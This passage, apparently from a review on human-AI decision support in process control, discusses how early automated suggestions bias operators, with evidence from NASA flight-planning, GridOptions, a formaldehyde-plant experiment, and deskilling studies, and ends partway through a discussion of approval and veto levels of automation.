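*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design made four times as many pilots accept a poor plan. That ratio compares four pilots with just one in the sketching group. If the tools made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The counts suggest a danger but are too small to estimate its size.

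Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic tool worked out routes in more than one direction rather than accepting its suggestion blindly. Several created the western route but rejected it because they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near its end. They then returned to the computer's route without examining its risks as closely. One pilot chose the eastern route but said afterwards that he would prefer the western one.

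An operator at the column could make the same mistake. If the program recommends waiting, the operator might consider lowering the load, see that this would put the product off specification, and go back to waiting without asking what a trip would cost.

The sketching tool also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of its ten users chose a southern route that took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than the northern one. Three pilots in that group had not looked at the wind map. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots went north. In the Cheyenne case, one pilot using the tool flew around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. The only pilot using the tool who took the eastern route chose it one leg at a time and never compared the whole route with a western one.

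### How an early suggestion changes the assessment

The research group repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan flights and follow their progress. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a NASA report, describes the procedure as otherwise identical. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's own evaluation influences how that person assesses the situation and compares the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push the person towards a poor decision.

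The first case in the pilots' experiment shows how this can happen. All 30 pilots went north of a storm and had to decide when to turn back south. Pilots who sketched had to choose each leg separately, so they zoomed in on the turning point and saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Six of the ten took a wider northern route, and their comments while working showed they were considering whether the forecast might be wrong. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with the other tools looked at the computer's route on a national map, where it appeared to clear the storm, and accepted it. All the routes were reasonable in this case, but the two groups had noticed different risks.

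Layton and colleagues therefore considered "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. A pilot who trusts the computer no more than a colleague does may still miss a risk, because checking a finished route involves looking at different information from building one. The researchers made a similar oversight: they had predicted that suggestions would make people think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not realised that this would matter in the first case.

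Suppose the first message at the column is "Probably warm cooling water. Wait." The operator checks the cooling valve, finds it fully open, which fits the diagnosis, and turns to the other alarms. An operator who has to work out a response without this message is more likely to ask where the liquid is going, and so check the drum.

Applying these findings to process plants takes some caution. A column reacts to every change the operator makes, whereas storms don't react to an aircraft's route, so operators have more chances than pilots to discover a mistake. The pilots also had a map that showed a whole plan with its main hazard, which most plants lack. But both settings have programs that ignore uncertainty in their inputs, which caused the poor suggestion. The experiments are good evidence that designers should test a support system with wrong advice, but weak evidence about how many operators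 would follow it.

### The case for critiques and delayed advice

If an early suggestion narrows what people look at, one remedy is to let them form their own assessment first. The operator enters a diagnosis or a plan, and the program responds only if it finds a problem. The operator can then compare the program's assessment with their own, and the program can correct oversights like those of the pilots who ignored the wind.

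Some support comes from blood testing. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared medical technologists who used a critiquing expert system with others who had no decision support. The critiquing group misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four test cases. This shows that a critique can improve on unaided work, but the study did not compare critiquing with a program that gives its answer first. Technologists testing laboratory samples also have more time to think than operators whose column will trip in minutes.

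The flight-planning experiment doesn't settle the question of timing either. Three of ten pilots chose the poor route when the computer suggested a route only on request, and four of ten did when it made the suggestion automatically. Giving advice only on request doesn't guarantee that people think first, because they may ask straight away. One pilot with the route-on-request tool looked briefly at the weather and then asked for a route with no turbulence or precipitation. Fewer pilots in the sketching group chose the poor route, which may mean that people need to do some of the planning themselves, or only that the sketching tool never gave them a poor route.

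Layton and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the computer displays the best route in each general direction, for example north and south of a storm. People would have to look at the data to choose between them. The researchers called this speculation and warned that people might fixate on the displayed routes and miss a better one. They also suggested that the computer could warn about routes close to a developing storm or leave them out.

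In the fourth case, pilots disagreed even with the same information. The northern route saved three minutes and about 2% in fuel, but the storm was drifting north. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept the original route. No one could say objectively who was right, which is a reason to let people create their own alternatives whatever the computer suggests.

### When there is no time to wait

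The main objection to critiques and delayed advice is that an operator in an emergency may have no plan for the system to criticise and no time to make one. For this reason, Lemoine and colleagues favoured finished solutions in emergencies.

How much time is available can be calculated. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, use the term "Last Time To Decide" for the latest moment when an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline:

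last time to decide = deadline − lead time

Without intervention, the column trips 13 minutes after the condenser fails. If a coordinated cut in load takes three minutes to carry out and take effect, the operator has to decide by minute 10. An alarm at minute 2 would leave eight minutes for that decision. A program could display the mass balance immediately, ask the operator for a diagnosis, and show its own recommendation at minute 6 if the operator had not entered a diagnosis by then. The operator would then have four minutes to check the recommendation. This rule depends on a reliable estimate of the deadline, which the program could not make if the drum-level sensor were stuck.

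Whether to delay advice also depends on how often the program is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that operators follow 40% of wrong recommendations when they see them before planning, but make an equally bad plan in only 10% of such cases when they plan first. If the program is wrong about 5% of faults, planning first avoids 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.015 bad decisions per fault, or 1.5 per 100 faults. If a missed deadline is as harmful as a bad decision, immediate advice is better when the delay would make operators miss the deadline in more than 1.5% of faults. If the program is wrong about 20% of faults, this threshold rises to 6%.

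It makes sense to give immediate advice for fast, familiar faults that the program handles well, and to delay it for slow or unfamiliar ones. However, the program may misclassify an unfamiliar fault as a familiar one.

### Evidence without a verdict

The program can also give evidence for and against several possibilities and leave the conclusion to the operator. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed this approach in 2023 and called it evaluative AI. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) argue in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* that, unlike recommendations people can only accept or reject, it makes use of their expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

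For the column, the display might look like this:

| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Failed condenser | The drum level is falling, and the cooling valve is fully open | This fault is rare |
| Warm cooling water | It is the usual cause of high pressure, and the valve is fully open | The water temperature is normal, and the drum level is falling |
| Too much boiling | The pressure is high | The steam flow is normal, and the drum level is falling |

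Showing the strength of the evidence has the clearest advantage over showing a verdict when the operator has local knowledge. In the earlier example, a falling drum level was 18 times as likely with a failed condenser as with warm water (90% against 5%), so the program, starting from a 10% chance of a failed condenser, arrived at about 67%. An operator who knows about the contractors, and so starts from 50%, should arrive at about 95% (odds of 18 to 1). The operator can work this out easily from the factor of 18, but not from "67%" alone, which combines the new evidence with the program's assumptions about past cases.

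With an evaluative display, the operator has to read more and combine the evidence mentally, which may be too much when a dozen alarms are active. The display can also omit the true cause, as can any display whose designers listed the possibilities in advance. The pilots who rejected the western route because of one patch of turbulence had access to the evidence on both sides, so displaying the evidence does not ensure that people weigh it well.

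### GridOptions

A control room at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands, already uses a tool that its developers describe as evaluative AI. Solar parks increasingly overload the lines in some areas of the country. Operators can relieve a line by switching connections inside substations so that power takes other paths, which avoids paying power stations to change their output. There are too many possible combinations for a person to search.

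Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a program that searches them for part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. Each option is a strategy, meaning a schedule that sets the grid's connections for every time step of the next day. The program produces strategies as follows:

1. It calculates the approximate power flows for every allowed arrangement of connections at each time step, including what would happen if any one element failed.
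2. It discards arrangements that overload the grid and favours those that remain usable for long periods.
3. It gives random weights to five objectives: low line loading in normal operation, low loading after a failure, few switching times, a simple arrangement and small changes between arrangements. It then finds the cheapest schedules for those weights, and repeats this with many other sets of weights.
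4. It groups the schedules by the substations they switch, and selects a few from each group.
5. It checks the selected schedules with the detailed simulator that TenneT already uses, and displays the results.

The cost in the third step is a weighted sum over the day:

cost = Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ(t)

where cᵢ(t) is the cost for objective i at time t and wᵢ is its weight. For a simplified example with two objectives, suppose schedule A has a loading cost of 0.98 and a switching cost of 0.10, while schedule B has costs of 0.85 and 0.40. B has the lower total only if loading gets more than about 70% of the weight. Varying the weights brings up both schedules, so the operator can decide how much extra switching a less heavily loaded line is worth.

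Grouping the schedules keeps the options different in what people would have to do. Without it, the best-scoring schedules might all switch the same substations at slightly different times. From each group, the program selects the best schedule on each objective, the best on average and a few with the fewest switching times. This usually gives 20 to 30 strategies a day. A similar program for the column could group plans by whether they change the load, restore the cooling or shut down, so that the screen would not fill with three plans for nearly identical loads.

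Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple strategies can often reduce the load on congested lines by 10% to 20%. In the first deployment, TenneT used a fixed shortlist of strategies, with simulations of how each would perform the next day. It did not give operators new strategies every day because the calculations took too long and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before using it. The developers planned to revise the shortlist, perhaps monthly, after going through new strategies with the operators.

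Faster computing solves only part of this problem. *Exact and evolutionary algorithms for sequential multi-objective* (2026) reports a method that computed every best trade-off for a highly congested day on TenneT's grid in under three minutes. The operators would still have to learn the new strategies.

All eight senior operators who used GridOptions took part in the user evaluation by Viebahn and colleagues. They averaged 90 out of 100 on 11 small tasks. None failed a task, although four needed help at some point. Only three operators rated workload and usability, and the researchers had chosen two of them for their excellent task results. All three reported minimal workload and high usability. The eight operators' trust averaged a moderate 69 out of 100 on a questionnaire about AI.

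In recordings, the same three operators first examined the default strategy, identified the overloaded hours and lines, and only then opened the alternatives. This order lets them assess the problem before they see a suggestion. But the evaluation included no poor options and no stressful situations, so it cannot show whether the order helps operators reject bad advice. The claim that the tool reduces over-reliance is still based only on its design.

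GridOptions also works in easier conditions than a plant emergency, because operators use it the evening before, when they can wait about an hour for results. It is therefore a better model for planning how to run a column during tomorrow's maintenance than for responding to a condenser failure. Use of such tools is still limited in power grids too. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that software for optimising grid connections remained in test environments or gave only limited support in control rooms.

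For the master's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) observed TenneT operators during parts of two shifts. Koster described the GridOptions program as one-directional because it gives operators context and recommendations but does not learn from them. The thesis proposes interfaces that adapt the exchange between operator and program to the time available.

### A two-way assistant for French operators

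The French project Cockpit Assistant Bidirectional (CAB) set out to design an assistant that learns from operators while they learn from it. The partners included the grid operator RTE, the railway company SNCF, the telecoms company Orange and the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation. *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2024) describes a single architecture meant to serve all four.

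In the grid scenario, a power line is about to overload. The assistant offers recommendations or background information when the operator asks. The operator can compare the recommendations, apply one or propose another solution. The assistant records its own actions and the operator's, and a learning module uses new data to retrain the part that makes recommendations. Another module is meant to estimate the operator's mental workload from physiological signals.

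Letting operators decide when to get advice avoids interrupting them, but they may not know that they need it. An operator who has mistaken a condenser failure for warm cooling water has no reason to ask for help. The assistant would need a way to object unprompted, at least when a trip is near.

An assistant that learns from operators' choices may also learn their mistakes. If operators often wait during a condenser failure because they misread the failure, the assistant may start to recommend waiting. It should learn from choices only after someone has checked how they turned out.

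The project held workshops in which operators and other specialists from each field identified needs, checked scenarios and commented on mock-ups of the screens. When the designers described the project in 2024, they had defined twelve scenarios but developed only one, managing an event. The prototype was still under development, and they planned to evaluate it with users next. The workshops are evidence that people who do the work found the functions relevant, but not that the assistant improves their decisions.

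### Supporting the operator's thinking

In *The supportive AI framework*, Waefler and colleagues (2025) want AI to do more than recommend. Their framework covers four human processes: making decisions, learning, trusting and staying motivated. It draws on theories of how experts decide in real settings, how people learn from experience and what makes work satisfying. A related paper, *A methodical approach to AI-supported human learning in complex task environments*, compares getting a solution from an AI system to being told the answer by a mathematics teacher, which does not teach students how to solve the problem.

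Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe four ways an interface can provide such support in power grids, railways and air traffic control (*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*). The examples here apply these four ways to the column.

| Kind of support | What it does | Example at the column |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Makes the assistance understandable | The display shows that 100 units leave the drum and 33 enter |
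| Exploration | Lets people investigate the problem | The operator tries several loads in a simulation |
| Animation | Prompts people to think or contribute | The program asks what would rule out warm cooling water |
| Mirroring | Shows people patterns in their own decisions | A review shows that the operator usually waits for the low-level alarm |

The frameworks are proposals drawn from theory that the GridOptions evaluation did not test. Mussi and colleagues also note that there are still few real examples of people and AI systems continuously learning from each other. Some parts would be easier to try in a plant than others. A question that makes the operator think takes time during an emergency, and a review of past decisions is useful only afterwards. Both could begin in simulator training, where an instructor can pause the simulated column at minute 6 and ask the operator for a diagnosis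 before revealing the program's.

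## What advice does to performance, awareness and skill

An operator who gets a diagnosis from a program may act sooner but understand less of what the plant is doing. After a few years of this help, the operator may also be less able to manage without it. Researchers in process control have mostly measured speed, less often understanding, and hardly ever skill after long use.

### Three tests of joint performance

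The easiest test for a support system is whether the operator does better with it than without it. A harder test is whether operator and machine together do better than the machine alone, because otherwise the plant might get better results by letting the machine act on its own. The third test is whether the operator can still cope when the machine fails.

A system can pass one test and fail the others. In this invented example, a program diagnoses 85 of 100 faults correctly. The table shows how many faults each party handles correctly.

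| Who handles the fault | When the program is right (85 faults) | When the program is wrong (15 faults) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Program alone | 85 | 0 | 85 |
| Operator with the program | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The operator handles ten more faults with the program than without it. The program alone would handle five more than that, because the operator rejects some good advice. When the program is wrong, the operator handles only four of 15 faults, compared with ten for an operator who never saw the advice. If an experiment reported only the operator's totals, the system would look like a success.

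### Measuring workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand a task makes on a person. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate the task's mental, physical and time demands, their own performance and effort, and how frustrated they felt. The index combines these six ratings.

Situation awareness means perceiving the state of the process, understanding it and foreseeing how it will develop. One way to measure it is to ask people to judge their own awareness afterwards. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) combines ten ratings into one score:

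SART = U − (D − S)

The total is U + S − D, where U is how well the person understood the situation, S is how much attention they had available for it, and D is how demanding it was. An operator at the failing condenser who scores 15 for U, 16 for S and 12 for D has a total of 19. If a program makes the situation feel simpler and D falls to 8, the total rises to 23, although the operator understands the column no better. People who have missed something important also cannot report missing it.

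In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a researcher tests operators' awareness by asking them questions while the simulation runs, such as which alarm matters most, why it is active and what will happen next. At the column, a good question about what will happen next would be how the drum level will change after the operator cuts the steam. Answers are harder to inflate than self-ratings, but the questions interrupt operators when they are busy.

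### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

One of the more detailed recent trials of AI advice in process control tested the recommender for the simulated formaldehyde plant (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*). Ninety-two volunteers worked in four groups of 23, each with slightly more help than the one before.

| Group | Alarms coloured by priority | Procedures | Recommender |
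|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | On paper | No |
| 2 | Yes | On paper | No |
| 3 | Yes | On screen | No |
| 4 | Yes | On screen | Yes |

Comparing groups 3 and 4 isolates the effect of the recommender. All participants faced the same three faults in the same order, from easiest to hardest. The first two were the tank faults described earlier, in the pressure controller and then in the main nitrogen supply. The third, a failed temperature controller in the heat recovery section, set off a flood of alarms. Only a worker in the field could repair it, so the participant had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

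Several papers analyse this experiment, so their results do not independently confirm one another. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compare 23 people without the recommender and 25 with it. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of 47 people but lists groups of 23 and 25, which add up to 48. The simulator, the faults and most of the authors are the same, so most of the participants almost certainly are too.

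Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, with some doctoral candidates, professors and other staff. Their average age was 25, and they had 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant. In the two groups that Abbas and colleagues compare, participants rated their familiarity with control rooms 2 out of 5 on average. The results could differ in either direction for a real crew, because experienced operators might need the advice less or might be better at spotting when it is wrong.

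### Faster reactions

Mietkiewicz and colleagues report average times in seconds for 21 people in each group. Reaction time runs from the start of the fault until the participant switches the relevant control to manual. Response time runs until the participant makes the main correction.

| Fault | Reaction without recommender | Reaction with recommender | Response without recommender | Response with recommender |
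|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature controller | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The differences in reaction time were statistically significant for the first two faults. For response time, only the difference in the nitrogen-supply fault was.

Timing started when the fault began, and the recommender could announce a fault before any alarm sounded, so part of the gain came from an earlier warning. An early alarm without advice might have produced some of the same improvement, but no group had one.

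For the third fault, a shorter response time may be a worse result. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) defines response time for this fault as survival time, or how long a participant kept the reactor under control. If the earlier table uses the same definition, participants with the recommender kept control for almost two minutes less on average. The difference was not significant (p = 0.08), but it gives no reason to think that the advice helped.

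### Success and failure

In Amazu and colleagues' 2025 analysis of 87 participants, the recommender made no significant difference to the error rate for any of the faults. They counted a run as an error if the plant shut down or the tank pressure failed to recover, or, for the third fault, if the reactor reached its highest temperature alarm. Nearly everyone managed the first fault anyway, so there was little room for improvement.

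People with the recommender also had fewer alarms in the first two faults. In the second, they set the pump power more accurately and ended with less serious consequences. The measure called overall performance is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because for these two faults it classifies people by how quickly they cleared the low-pressure alarm, so it mostly measures speed again.

Colouring alarms by priority, a much simpler aid than a recommender, had the clearest effect on errors. In the third fault, the group with coloured alarms made significantly fewer errors than the group whose alarms were all white (p = 0.034). A plant with a badly organised alarm list may therefore gain more from fixing the list than from adding a recommender.

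These results only partly address the first test and barely address the other two. Abbas and colleagues ran the programs that calculate exact settings on their own, with no participant, and the programs brought the tank pressure and the reactor temperature back under control. In the third fault, the calculated setting kept changing and people followed it less accurately. The programs alone might well have done better than the participants. However, the researchers had trained the programs for exactly these faults, and no plant can train programs for every fault it will meet. The researchers never switched the recommender off partway through a run or deliberately made it give wrong advice, so the experiment did not test how people cope when it fails.

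### Did awareness rise or fall?

Abbas and colleagues say in their abstract and conclusion that the recommender increased situation awareness, but in their results and discussion they report that awareness was lower in the group with the recommender. The detailed tables in Mietkiewicz and colleagues' paper support the finding of lower awareness.

| Measure of awareness | Result with the recommender | p-value |
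|---|---|---|
| SART, ten self-ratings | No significant difference on any | 0.10 or higher |
| SPAM, question during alarm handling | Lower | Below 0.005 |
| SPAM, question while planning | No significant difference | 0.14 |
| SPAM, question after the intervention | Lower | Below 0.005 |
| SPAM, combined score | Lower | Below 0.005 |

Awareness did not rise on either measure, and it fell on SPAM. The SART figures in Abbas and colleagues' paper cannot support the claim of an increase, because the printed formula is demand minus attention available, which leaves out understanding.

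The fall on SPAM is less certain than the p-values suggest, because the groups were asked different questions at different times. In the wording listed by Amazu and colleagues, people without the recommender had to choose which of two alarms to check first and explain why, while people with it were asked what the support system was for. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that the recommender group got its first question as early as minute 2, while many others got theirs around minute 6.

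The last question was the same for everyone. Participants had to say what would change in the system after their action, and why. The recommender group scored lower on this question too, which is the best evidence that awareness really fell. The researchers who scored the answers from 1 to 5 knew which group each person was in, so some bias is still possible.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through a procedure take longer but learn more about the situation. The eye-tracking recordings fit this explanation, since people with the recommender looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. At the distillation column, an operator who follows an instruction to cut the load may save the column without noticing that the drum was emptying. That gap would matter only at the next step, for example if the product valve then stuck open.

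### A small change in workload

The abstracts of both papers also report lower workload. In Mietkiewicz and colleagues' tables, the overall index and five of its six parts did not differ significantly between the groups; only frustration was significantly lower with the recommender. If the seven comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one would look significant by accident is about 30%.

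Smartwatches recorded a slightly lower heart rate in the recommender group, but the result was borderline. It came from 31 people, and the researchers did not adjust for differences in resting heart rate. The recommender may have made the task less annoying, but the evidence that it also made the task less demanding is weak.

### What people did with the advice

Many participants in the group with access to the recommender did not use it. In the lessons-learnt paper, Amazu and colleagues report that many preferred the on-screen procedures, and that some turned to the recommender only when they were running out of time. Several did not notice a suggestion straight away. Others skipped a crucial step of the advice and failed to solve the problem.

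Some participants tried to follow the advice and the procedure together, although the two only partly overlapped. Participants who thought the two conflicted became confused and stopped using the recommender. Comparing whole groups therefore mixes people who followed the advice with people who ignored it, and may understate both its benefits and its harms. Comparing users with non-users would not solve this, because participants chose whether to use the recommender, and those who used it may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

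All participants had trouble with the third fault. A supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the others. Advice about what to prioritize is hard to follow when dozens of signals keep going off.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators use their own judgement before the recommender shows its suggestions. This matches the case for delayed advice in flight planning, but they drew it from watching participants. The experiment did not compare immediate with delayed suggestions.

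### Predicting a failed response

Software that detected early that an operator was about to fail could call for help. In a 2025 paper, Amazu and colleagues looked for warning signs in data that a plant's control system already records, such as the number of alarms and the displays an operator opens. They tried a Bayesian network and logistic regression, which estimates the probability of error from a weighted sum of these signs.

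The network classified 89.5% of runs correctly, but most of that accuracy comes from knowing which fault occurred, because the third fault was much harder than the others. Based on the network's estimates, a rule that always predicts failure in the third fault and success in the other two would be right about 82% of the time. The behavioural data add the remaining seven or eight percentage points.

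The number of alarms was the best predictor of whether participants saved the plant, followed by the fault itself. Reaction time did not predict this in either model, although faster reactions were the recommender's clearest benefit. Participants who switched to manual control within a minute were apparently no more likely to save the plant than those who took four minutes.

The two models also disagree about which group did best in the third fault. The table gives their estimated chances of success.

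| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The regression uses a single weight for group number, so it tends to show a steady rise or fall from group 1 to group 4 and was very unlikely to show a peak at group 2, even if there was one. Its figures are therefore weak evidence that the recommender gave people the best chance in a flood of alarms.

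When the researchers added the questionnaires, higher SART scores predicted success, while SPAM scores and training did not enter the model. But people filled in SART after the run. Someone who has just watched the reactor overheat is likely to rate their own understanding low, so the rating may result from the failure.

Abbas and colleagues used another kind of model to predict failure in the third fault from similar records, and reported an accuracy of 95.8%. They left a live test, in which the program would intervene before the failure, for later work. That test would also need to count false warnings, since an operator who is coping well does not need an extra message.

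### A nuclear experiment with students

An earlier experiment had more favourable results. Hsieh and colleagues (2012) built a system that helps operators of a nuclear power plant find the right procedure for an abnormal event. It filters out irrelevant information and puts critical alarms first. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, 32 graduate students with similar backgrounds to new operators took part after training and a qualification test. With the system, errors and decision time each fell by 25%, and accuracy rose by 18%. The students also reported less mental workload.

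These percentages suggest that the task was difficult. If the fall in errors and the rise in accuracy are both relative changes for the same set of decisions, the students were wrong about 42% of the time without the system and 31% of the time with it. The system passes the first test, but an operator who picks the wrong procedure three times in ten would still need someone to check their choices.

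Choosing a procedure is also a narrower task than controlling a disturbance, because the right answer is already in a database. Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that the study did not measure situation awareness. Kang and Lee (2022) did not measure it either, though awareness matters most with systems like their nuclear emergency system, which removed 95% of the operator's tasks in scenario tests.

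### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

None of these participants used the advice for long enough to lose a skill. The classic argument that they eventually would comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who had studied process operators. It can be set out in six steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
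2. The operator is left to monitor the automation and to take over when it cannot cope.
3. Taking over requires practised skill, both in controlling the process and in diagnosing faults.
4. It also requires a current picture of the plant, including what has happened recently and what is likely to happen next.
5. People keep their skill by using it, and they form the picture by controlling the process. Automation removes much of both.
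6. The operator is therefore least prepared when the automation fails, and the faults that defeat automation are often unusually difficult.

Bainbridge supported the fourth step by observing that some operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator at the distillation column who needed even 15 minutes to do this would be too late, because the column trips after 13 minutes.

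Laboratory research has shown that people cannot pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. It is also odd to ask a person to check a machine that engineers installed because it does the job better than people.

Bainbridge warned that early experience with automation could be misleading. The first operators of an automated plant had learned to run it by hand and still had those skills, but their successors would lack them. The most reliable systems might need the largest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice at work.

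Bainbridge wrote mainly about automatic control, but the argument also applies to advice, with one difference. An operator who carries out a program's recommendations still moves the valves, so control skills get some practice, but diagnostic skills go unused. Suppose a program correctly identifies 20 condenser failures over several years and the operator approves each plan. When the drum-level sensor sticks during the next failure, the operator has cut the load 20 times but may never have worked out for themselves why it was necessary.

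### Objections to the argument

One objection is that training can replace the lost practice. Bainbridge recommended simulators and suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. The objection weakens the fifth step for faults that instructors can foresee, but training helps less with unforeseen faults, for which instructors can teach only general methods of reasoning.

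Some skills fade much more slowly than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. This evidence comes from aviation, but it suggests that control room operators are more at risk of losing skill in diagnosis, which a support system takes over, than in valve control.

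A more basic objection is that losing a skill can be worth it. Suppose an operator alone handles 80% of faults. A program handles 95% correctly, and an operator who has lost practice copes with only half of the rest. Together they handle

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

or 97.5%. The operator is much less skilled and the plant is much safer, if all faults are equally serious.

An advisory program may not leave a plant better off, even if it reduces the total number of mishandled faults. Of every 100 faults, the program would solve 95. A skilled operator working without it mishandles 19 of those 95 and one of the other five. An unpractised operator working with it mishandles none of the 95 and 2.5 of the other five. The program therefore prevents 19 ordinary failures and adds 1.5 rare ones. If a rare failure does about 13 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the benefit disappears. That ratio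 is easy to reach in a plant where ordinary failures lose a few hours of production and rare ones cause fires.

The calculation also assumes that the operator accepts all the good advice and notices every time the program is wrong. Either assumption would be hard to defend for an operator who no longer diagnoses faults independently.

### Recent evidence of lost skill

The most direct evidence about experienced users of AI advice comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the software before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can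 turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations, and the comparison covers a few months on either side of the change. If the software caused the decline, their expertise did not prevent it. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never had the software. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed over the same period. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also more like noticing an abnormal trend than working out its cause.

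*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers completed tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Developers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

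In a control room, this result is most relevant to new staff. An operator who joins a plant with a good diagnostic program may never acquire the skill that older colleagues risk losing. The result also suggests that how people use the program matters, which fits with the proposals for interfaces that make operators think before they see an answer. Neither study involved process operators, so it is not known how quickly diagnostic skill would fade in a plant.

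### Human-AI teams in other fields

In the formaldehyde experiment, the AI gave people some benefit, but it was doubtful that people with the AI did better than the AI alone. This pattern is common elsewhere. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

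The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people chose between options, and most control-room advice concerns such choices. The combination tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. This is probably because people who know a subject well are also better at judging when to accept advice about it. If so, a further consequence of Bainbridge's argument is that an operator who loses diagnostic skill may also lose the ability to add anything to the program's diagnosis.

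Explanations do not seem to solve the problem by themselves. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that people performed better with AI advice and explanations than without help, but no better than with the AI's predictions alone.

These averages cover tasks as different as medical diagnosis and spotting fake reviews, and few of the experiments resemble controlling a process that keeps changing while the operator thinks. The experiments also measure accuracy on a set of cases. In a refinery, an operator who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if that operator prevents the worst accidents, which are too rare to appear in such experiments.

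### What a single session misses

Participants in the formaldehyde experiment spent about an hour on the three faults, and Amazu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only immediate effects. Most experiments on AI advice share this limit, and repeated use could change the results.

The people who overlooked the support system's suggestions or forgot to acknowledge them would probably stop doing so within a few shifts. With enough experience, operators might also learn which kinds of fault the system gets wrong. But a long run of correct advice gives them less reason to check it, and they get no practice at diagnosing the faults the system diagnoses for them. A first session comes too early to show whether the gains or the losses would be larger.

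Even a long study can miss a decline in operators' ability to catch wrong advice if it measures only overall success. Suppose a program is right in 90% of faults and operators always accept correct advice. In the first month, operators catch 60% of the wrong advice, so overall success is 96%. Two years later they catch only 20%, and overall success is 92%. Reliably detecting the fall from 96% to 92% would take about 550 simulated faults at each date. If the researchers used only faults on which the program is wrong, about 20 at each date would be enough to detect the fall from 60% to 20%.

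A plant could run such a study in its normal simulator training. Every few months, each operator would diagnose some faults with the program switched off and others while it gave wrong advice. Crews on a similar unit that does not yet have the program would do the same exercises, because diagnostic skill might also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

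## Letting the machine act within limits

A program that only advises leaves the operator to carry out the plan. Engineers can also connect the program to the control system so that it sends commands itself. They then have to decide which commands need a person's agreement, and what happens if nobody answers.

### Approval, veto and fixed bounds

Under approval, level 5 on the ten-step scale of automation, the program waits for the operator to accept its command. Under veto, level 6, it carries out the command after a countdown unless the operator objects. A program allowed to act within fixed bounds carries out a command immediately if the command is on a permitted list and its value is in a permitted range.

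Approval and veto differ mainly when the operator is too busy to respond. Under approval the program then does nothing, and under a veto it acts. Let p be the probability that the command is right, M the loss if the plant goes without a command it needed, and W the loss from a wrong command. If nobody responds, acting is better when

p > W / (W + M)

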